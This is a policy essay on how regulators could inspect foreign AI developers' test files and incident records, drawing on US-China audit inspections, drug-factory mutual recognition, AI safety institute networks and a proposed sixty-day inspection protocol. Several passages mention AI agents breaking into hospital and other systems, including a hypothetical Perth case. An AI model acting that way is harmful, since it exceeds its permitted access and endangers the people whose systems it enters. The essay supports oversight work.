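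China's data export rules add another obstacle. A company must pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Since March 2024, it hasn't had to treat data as important unless the authorities have said so, either directly or in a public notice. An ordinary test summary might therefore need no assessment, but the transcript of an attack on a simulated Chinese power grid might. If the EU's AI Office demanded that transcript and Beijing refused permission, the developer would have to break either EU or Chinese law. Chinese companies can sometimes cooperate with foreign regulators, as DeepSeek did when it answered South Korea's questions, but that investigation was about privacy, not dangerous capabilities.

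The United States has mostly threatened the governments that make the demands. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump said he might impose tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that hurt American technology companies. In December, the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Vice President JD Vance criticised foreign regulation of American platforms again in early 2026, according to City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’*.

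Congress is considering two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would go further. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Byrne as saying that either would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court. Byrne campaigns for the GRANITE Act and presents it as protection against foreign censorship, so it might not cover a request for hacking tests. If either bill did cover such requests, an official in Brussels might hesitate to send one to a developer in San Francisco.

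These measures discourage foreign demands, but they don't forbid developers from answering them. Other American rules may conflict with such demands. The Stored Communications Act generally bars communications companies from giving the content of users' messages to foreign governments, though it is unclear how far this covers chatbot conversations. In August 2025, the FTC chair also warned technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security at a foreign government's request might break US consumer law. Internal test files raise fewer of these problems than usage logs, which is another reason for a regulator to ask for them first.

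US restrictions draw similar complaints. China's commerce ministry said the ban on DeepSeek in US federal agencies violated an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Blasting News' *Cina* (2026).

Europe has blocking laws too. A French law of 1968 forbids sending certain commercial and technical documents abroad for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, except through treaty channels. The maximum penalty for an individual is six months in prison and an €18,000 fine. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that this law did not automatically excuse French companies from American demands for evidence. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to accept a blocking law as an automatic excuse. It should ask the developer to identify the exact law, apply to its own government for permission, and meanwhile produce everything the law doesn't cover.

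### Should regulators inspect across borders?

The case for cross-border inspection is that the harm and the evidence can be in different countries. The developer's own government may have no power to demand the records, or little interest in an incident that hurt only foreigners. If foreign developers could ignore local rules, those that obeyed the rules would be at a disadvantage, and some might move abroad. Ofcom's enforcement director, Suzanne Cater, compares online services to toys, since companies may not sell unsafe toys to British children, wherever the companies are based.

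Inspection can also uncover facts that regulators couldn't learn otherwise. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that Ofcom hadn't known what Grok was doing with sexualised images until it investigated, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He added that X had since changed.

The strongest objection to letting regulators demand records from foreign developers is that every government could claim the same power. If Britain may demand a Californian developer's full hacking transcripts because Britons use its model, Russia may demand them on the same ground. Thirty regulators might also ask for the same file in different formats, which would be a nuisance for OpenAI but could overwhelm a smaller company.

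Cross-border rules can also affect people who have no say in them. Ofcom says the act it enforces doesn't require websites to restrict what people in other countries see, and a website can treat British visitors differently. If a regulator demands that a developer retrain its model, the change is harder to confine to one country, because the developer would probably serve the same weights everywhere. A request for existing records has much less effect on foreign users, so it needs less justification.

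Critics add that unenforceable laws burden only the companies that choose to obey them. Byrne's own figures weaken this argument, because they suggest that open defiance is rare. He says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, though the others may not all have complied in full.

A reasonable rule would let a regulator demand records about a model sold in its country, or about an incident that caused harm there. It should not let officials enter foreign premises without the host government's consent, or demand a copy of the weights when remote testing would be enough. If the developer has no business in the country and refuses to comply, the regulator will need help from a government with jurisdiction over the developer's offices and servers.

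## What could agreements between governments add?

American officials with the right legal powers could enter a developer's offices in San Francisco on behalf of a foreign regulator, or take the regulator's inspectors with them. Governments already help one another in this way with criminal evidence, securities fraud, medicines and nuclear material, under four main kinds of arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who asks | Who inspects | What may be passed on | What follows a refusal |
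|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal assistance in a single case | A prosecutor or court, usually through a justice ministry | Police or courts where the evidence is | Evidence for the case named in the request | Usually only a diplomatic complaint |
| Information sharing between regulators | One regulator asks another directly | The regulator that receives the request, using its own powers | Documents and answers, for agreed uses | The other side may stop sharing in return |
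| Mutual recognition of inspections | A regulator asks for a report on an inspection its partner has done | The home regulator | Inspection reports | The foreign regulator inspects for itself or keeps the product out |
| Joint or international inspectorate | The inspectorate, or a member government | Inspectors from several countries | Findings, to member governments | A report to the governing body, which may seek sanctions |

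Legal assistance treaties suit investigations of a single serious crime. If an AI agent broke into a hospital in Lyon, a French judge could ask the US Justice Department for the agent's transcript under a treaty, and an American court could order the developer to produce it. But President Obama's review group on surveillance reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. A developer that deleted transcripts after 30 days would no longer have the transcript by then, unless French officials had quickly obtained an order to preserve it. The treaties also mostly cover crimes, so they are little use to an official who only wants to check whether a developer tested its model properly.

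Regulators can share information faster because they deal with each other directly. More than 120 securities regulators have signed a 2002 memorandum under which they collect bank records and statements for one another. A regulator can join only if its own law lets it collect and share such evidence. An AI agreement would need the same condition, because a home regulator can't share a test file it has no power to obtain.

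In the United States, the FTC comes closest to having that power. Under a 2006 law, it can demand documents for a foreign agency that is investigating conduct similar to what American consumer law forbids. That might cover a developer that lied to foreign customers about its safety tests, but probably not one that merely kept poor records. The power expires in 2027 unless Congress renews it.

A joint inspectorate can work even between governments that don't trust each other's officials. Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, set one up in 1991, and each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear material.

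### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

The closest precedent for AI comes from accounting. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must hire auditors to check their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects those auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found, and decide whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

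The board inspects audit firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out for over a decade. Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) recounts that China's securities regulator restricted access to audit papers in 2009, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, which ended in deadlock because the board thought China was withholding too much.

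Congress then passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The law requires the board to decide whether a foreign government is preventing it from carrying out complete inspections. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, identifies the companies that use the affected auditors. If it identifies a company three years in a row, it must ban trading in that company's shares. The board issued its first findings against China in 2021, so the bans could have begun in 2024. They would have affected about 200 companies, together worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*.

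On 26 August 2022, the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that day lists three terms:

- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese officials.
- Its inspectors can see complete working papers and keep the information they need.
- It can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits it examines.

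The SEC didn't release the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two governments described it differently. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese officials spoke of "thorough communications" in planning inspections and said Chinese data laws would govern what left the country. For some sensitive information, inspectors could read the full papers but not take copies. The SEC expected American investigators to question witnesses directly and make their own transcripts, while China said its officials would "take part in and assist in" the interviews, according to Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*. China also presented the deal as allowing each side to inspect in the other's jurisdiction, according to China Justice Observer's *China and US sign audit oversight cooperation agreement*.

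The board tested the agreement before accepting that China had complied. Its December account, also titled *FACT SHEET* (2022), says that more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. They started with five audits and added three more as they learned about the firms' work, including one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. They also requested two large sets of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, and received both on time. On 15 December 2022 the board withdrew its findings against China. The same month, Congress shortened the countdown to a trading ban from three years to two.

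The PCAOB (2023) published the results the following May. In seven of the eight audits, including all four at KPMG Huazhen, inspectors believed the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its work. The rate can't be generalized to all Chinese audits, because the board chooses which audits to inspect partly by their risk. The board said it had found similar problems in other places it was inspecting for the first time. Still, investors had relied on these audits for years while the board could not read the files.

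In November 2023 the board went on to fine three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm and its only partner over work for the coffee chain Luckin and two other companies. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) gives the accompanying fine as $75,000.

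American officials are still unsure how complete the access is. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reports that the SEC's chair told senators in February that new board members would examine suspicions that China was gaming the deal. In October, the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). The Shanghai inspection is a sign of progress, since China said in 2022 that the Americans would have to work from Hong Kong.

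### What AI lacks

The threat of delisting achieved in under two years what more than ten years of talks had not. An AI regulator would struggle to make an equally strong threat. Chinese companies wanted access to the world's largest stock market, which only the United States could give them, and Beijing wanted them to keep it. American AI developers want foreign customers, but they can raise money and sell to a huge market at home. Their government has also shown more interest in shielding them from foreign regulators than in letting those regulators inspect their records.

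The audit law also required the SEC to act once the board had made its finding for enough years in a row, so Beijing knew roughly when its companies would lose their listings. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but no AI law requires it to do so after a set number of refusals, so a developer can hope the Commission never will.

The audit board also had records to inspect and written standards for judging them. American law requires auditors to keep their working papers for seven years. An AI inspector could not rely on either, because none of the main AI laws in force requires a developer to keep a complete test file, and evaluators disagree about how to run many of the tests.

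Secrecy would also be harder. A leaked hacking transcript might help someone attack a power grid, which is more serious than the embarrassment or share price movement that a leaked audit file might cause a company. The arrangement for reading sensitive papers without copying them is therefore the part of the Chinese agreement most worth borrowing.

### Mutual recognition of drug-factory inspections

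The EU and the United States reached their agreement on drug factories without any such threat. Both already inspected factories against similar standards of good manufacturing practice, and each was sending inspectors to factories the other had just visited. By relying on each other's inspections, they could send those inspectors to riskier sites elsewhere.

The United States and the European Union took two decades to start relying on each other's inspections. A 1998 trade agreement provided for mutual recognition, but the two sides never finished the assessments needed to put it into practice. In 2012, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clear authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014, the FDA watched European auditors examine national inspectorates, and European officials assessed the FDA. The revised arrangement took effect in November 2017 with eight EU countries,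 and the FDA accepted the last of the 28 in July 2019.

Under this arrangement, if the FDA wants to know about a factory in Ireland, it normally asks for the Irish inspectors' report instead of sending its own team. In 2017, the FDA also agreed to share full inspection reports, including trade secrets, with its European partners, who had committed to keep them confidential. Each side can still inspect the other's factories when it has a reason to. The arrangement initially left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma so the regulators could begin with simpler products.

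An AI version would need a competent inspectorate on each side, and the United States has no federal one. California has begun to build one possible substitute. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Governor Newsom has signed laws setting standards for independent verification organisations and creating a registry of AI evaluators. A foreign regulator could agree to accept reports from evaluators who meet those standards, but it would be relying on evaluators with conflicts of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind both laws, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in.

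Recognition of an inspection report would also have to expire quickly. A report on a drug factory may stay useful for a year or more, since the building and machinery change slowly, but a report on an AI system can become outdated within weeks. Governments could agree to recognise a report only for the exact version and settings it names, and to require the developer to tell both regulators about significant changes.

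### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. In November 2024, ten members, including the UK, the United States, Japan, Australia and the EU, launched an international network of these institutes. In the first joint exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in different languages. Later exercises covered AI agents, including tests of hacking and fraud. The main purpose was to learn how differences in method change the results, which governments would need to know for any system of mutual recognition. For example, if Japanese and British testers get different scores because they set different token limits, neither can safely rely on the other's report.

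The institutes needed neither legal powers nor Meta's permission to test Llama, because its weights were public. But the network has no power of its own to demand access to a closed model. The British institute has no statutory right to inspect, and its American counterpart works with developers through voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate, but only for the purposes set out in the AI Act.

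The AI Office could, however, pass on some of what it learns. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. If Australia's future regulator signed one, it might get an American developer's test results from the Commission without having to compel the developer itself. The Commission would still need its own reason to request them.

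Jefferson Public Radio, citing Finland's foreign ministry, reports that nearly 30 countries also backed a 2026 joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. Such a statement doesn't give any of them the right to enter a laboratory. The World Internet Conference found particularly clear gaps in how countries share information about risks with each other and practise responding together. It called for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable results, which is close to what the network already does.

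### Australia's offshore proposal

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI has suggested giving the network a more formal role. According to Piper Alderman's description of the committee's final report, frontier developers would have to accept independent auditing and embedded evaluators. Developers that train their models overseas could meet the same requirements through the network of AI institutes and related organisations. The committee also wants more money for Australia's own institute.

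The idea is sensible for a country where few, if any, developers train frontier models. Australia could use the work of a larger institute instead of sending its own staff to California for every new model, and a developer could satisfy several governments with one evaluation. But an Australian law can't give a British or American institute the power to enter a developer's premises. If a developer refused the institute's request, Australia could only say that the developer hadn't met Australian requirements and apply whatever penalty the law allowed.

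The law would therefore have to specify which institutes count, what they must test, and whether the Australian regulator gets the full report or only a statement that the model passed. It should require the full report, because an official can't tell from a pass whether the evaluator had a week or a month, or whether the filters were on. "Related organisations" also needs a definition, since it could include private firms the developer pays.

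Even a thorough evaluation wouldn't replace an investigation. An institute that tested OpenAI's public models in June 2026 would have had no reason to find the transcript of the Medicare breach, which came from an internal agent. Australia would need a separate arrangement to get records after an incident. For now, the proposal gives neither Australia nor the network any new powers.

### A protocol for one inspection

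Suppose an agent belonging to a Californian developer breaks into a hospital booking system in Perth. Suppose also that Australia has set up its planned regulator, and that the United States has created a federal one that can enter a developer's premises and demand records. The two regulators could follow a timetable like this, agreed before any incident.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Australia sends its request to the American regulator and the developer. The developer stops deleting related records. |
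| 3 | The American regulator accepts, or refuses with reasons. Silence counts as a refusal. |
| 7 | The developer supplies a list of every relevant run, with a hash of each transcript. |
| 14 | A joint inspection begins and lasts up to ten working days. |
| 35 | The regulators sign a draft list of agreed facts and missing evidence. |
| 42 | Either regulator may require a return visit of up to five working days. |
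| 60 | The regulators issue their final reports. |

The return visit is included because METR's investigators at OpenAI, after the Hugging Face breach, discovered gaps in the data only after drafting their findings. Sixty days should be soon enough for the inspection, which establishes what happened and who was responsible, because the developer would already have had to report the incident and stop the agent.

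Australia could start the procedure by showing evidence of harm there, such as the hospital's server log, or by pointing to an unanswered safety question about a model on sale in the country. It wouldn't have to prove that the developer had broken the law, because it would need the records to do that. Its request would have to name the system, the dates and the questions, so that it couldn't use one break-in as an excuse to search the whole company.

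American officials would lead the inspection at the developer's offices, since only they would have legal authority there. Two Australian inspectors would choose transcripts at random from the list, question engineers directly, and have the team rerun the agent on the developer's servers, where the weights would remain.

The Australians could take home the findings, the times and counts of events, and redacted transcripts. They could read working attack code and other people's conversations only on the premises, and couldn't copy them. The American regulator would have five days to check each document before it left. Australia could use the material only to investigate the incident and enforce its AI safety law, and couldn't pass it to trade negotiators, intelligence agencies or competitors. It would also need to protect the documents from publication, given how quickly the emails about the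 Medicare breach became public.

If the regulators disagreed about the facts, they could regrade the transcripts or repeat the test. If that didn't settle it, each would publish its own conclusion beside the facts they agreed on. They would choose an independent expert in advance to settle disputes about redaction. The expert would read the hidden passage and decide within a week. The American government would probably insist on a final right to withhold material for national security. In return, it should have to say in writing which of Australia's questions it was leaving unanswered.

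### If the home government refuses

Now suppose the White House regards the request as an attack on an American company, and the American regulator refuses it on day 3. Australia loses the right to enter the offices, so it cannot question engineers there or check that the list of runs is complete. It can still ask the developer directly, test the public model, and open a sealed deposit if Australian law has required one. The developer may cooperate unless its government forbids it to. OpenAI cooperated to some extent by sending an executive to the Sydney hearing.

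Quiet obstruction could be harder to deal with than an open refusal. The American regulator might accept the request, spend a month vetting the Australian inspectors, steer them towards harmless files and sit in on every interview. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2022 that China might obstruct audit inspections in much the same way. Fixed deadlines would help, because Australia could treat a missed one as a refusal. Australia should also ask early for the records it expects to be hardest to get, as the audit board did when it picked state-owned companies.

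A refusal should have a consequence that everyone knows beforehand. Australia could pass a law under which, after two refusals in two years, its government agencies and public hospitals would stop buying new models from developers in the refusing country. This would punish companies for their government's decision. The American audit law also did this to Chinese companies, which is partly why it put pressure on Beijing. An AI law could be fairer by exempting any developer that handed over the records itself.

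Australia alone probably couldn't make the threat effective. The hypothetical developer with $20 billion in turnover earned $100 million a year in a small market, and only part of that would come from public bodies. Thirty countries of that size acting together would account for $3 billion. Canada's ambassador to the UN, David Lametti, has proposed something similar, telling Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries working with California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the joint statement's guidelines.

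California would bring the most to such a group, because it has authority over companies based there. But the US Constitution bars states from making binding agreements with foreign governments without Congress's consent, so California could probably offer only informal cooperation. The other members would each have to risk American tariffs over an inspection that might concern only one of them. They have signed a joint statement, but agreeing to lose trade would be a much bigger commitment.

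The protocol therefore cannot make a home government cooperate if it is determined not to, though it does produce a dated refusal that other countries can see and act on. It would work best between governments that already want to help each other but lack a settled way to do it. It would be useful for an incident involving a British developer and a Japanese hospital, for example, but most of the leading developers are in the United States and China.

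### An international agency

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a permanent International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the agency would set common safeguards and monitor whether national regulatory systems met them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA supports civilian nuclear power.

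Belfield would back this up with control over chips. Countries without a regulatory system that the agency had certified couldn't import the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. He argues that this could work because few companies make the chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods under export control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The agency would also have few developers to watch, perhaps five to ten.

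An international agency would have advantages over a series of agreements between pairs of countries. A developer might face one inspection instead of thirty. Governments could share the few people who know how to test a frontier model. Rival countries might also accept a mixed team that neither controlled. China and the United States, for example, are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors to an AI laboratory, but each might admit such a team if the other did too.

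Sceptics doubt that governments would agree to it. Matt O'Shaughnessy, a former State Department official now at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI would be very hard to create before the United States had a domestic one. The FRONTIER Act would provide part of a domestic framework, but Congress hasn't passed it. Other countries also couldn't easily use the chip sanction to discipline the United States, because it has so much influence over the supply of advanced chips.

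The comparison with nuclear inspection is also imperfect. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the copy, and whether testers find a model dangerous depends partly on how hard they try. Belfield's agency would be better at finding a large secret training run, which needs a huge data centre, than at finding ten missing transcripts. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers no longer needed so much computing power in one place, for example because they could spread training across many sites.

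Existing agencies also depend on the cooperation of the governments they inspect. North Korea refused a special IAEA inspection in 1993 and expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, but no government used that power in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may have lacked strong enough suspicions, or feared the consequences if an inspection found nothing. An AI agency that waited for a member to make an accusation might never inspect anyone, so it would need a schedule of routine inspections.

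Belfield expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build, and he puts trial inspections at the end of his plan, after the institutes have developed common tests and governments have agreed on safeguards. Governments could hold a trial much sooner, without a treaty. Two regulators and one willing developer could practise the sixty-day protocol on an invented break-in, using a real model and real transcripts. They would learn whether the developer can find its own files, how long it takes to clear a foreign inspector, and which redactions cause arguments.
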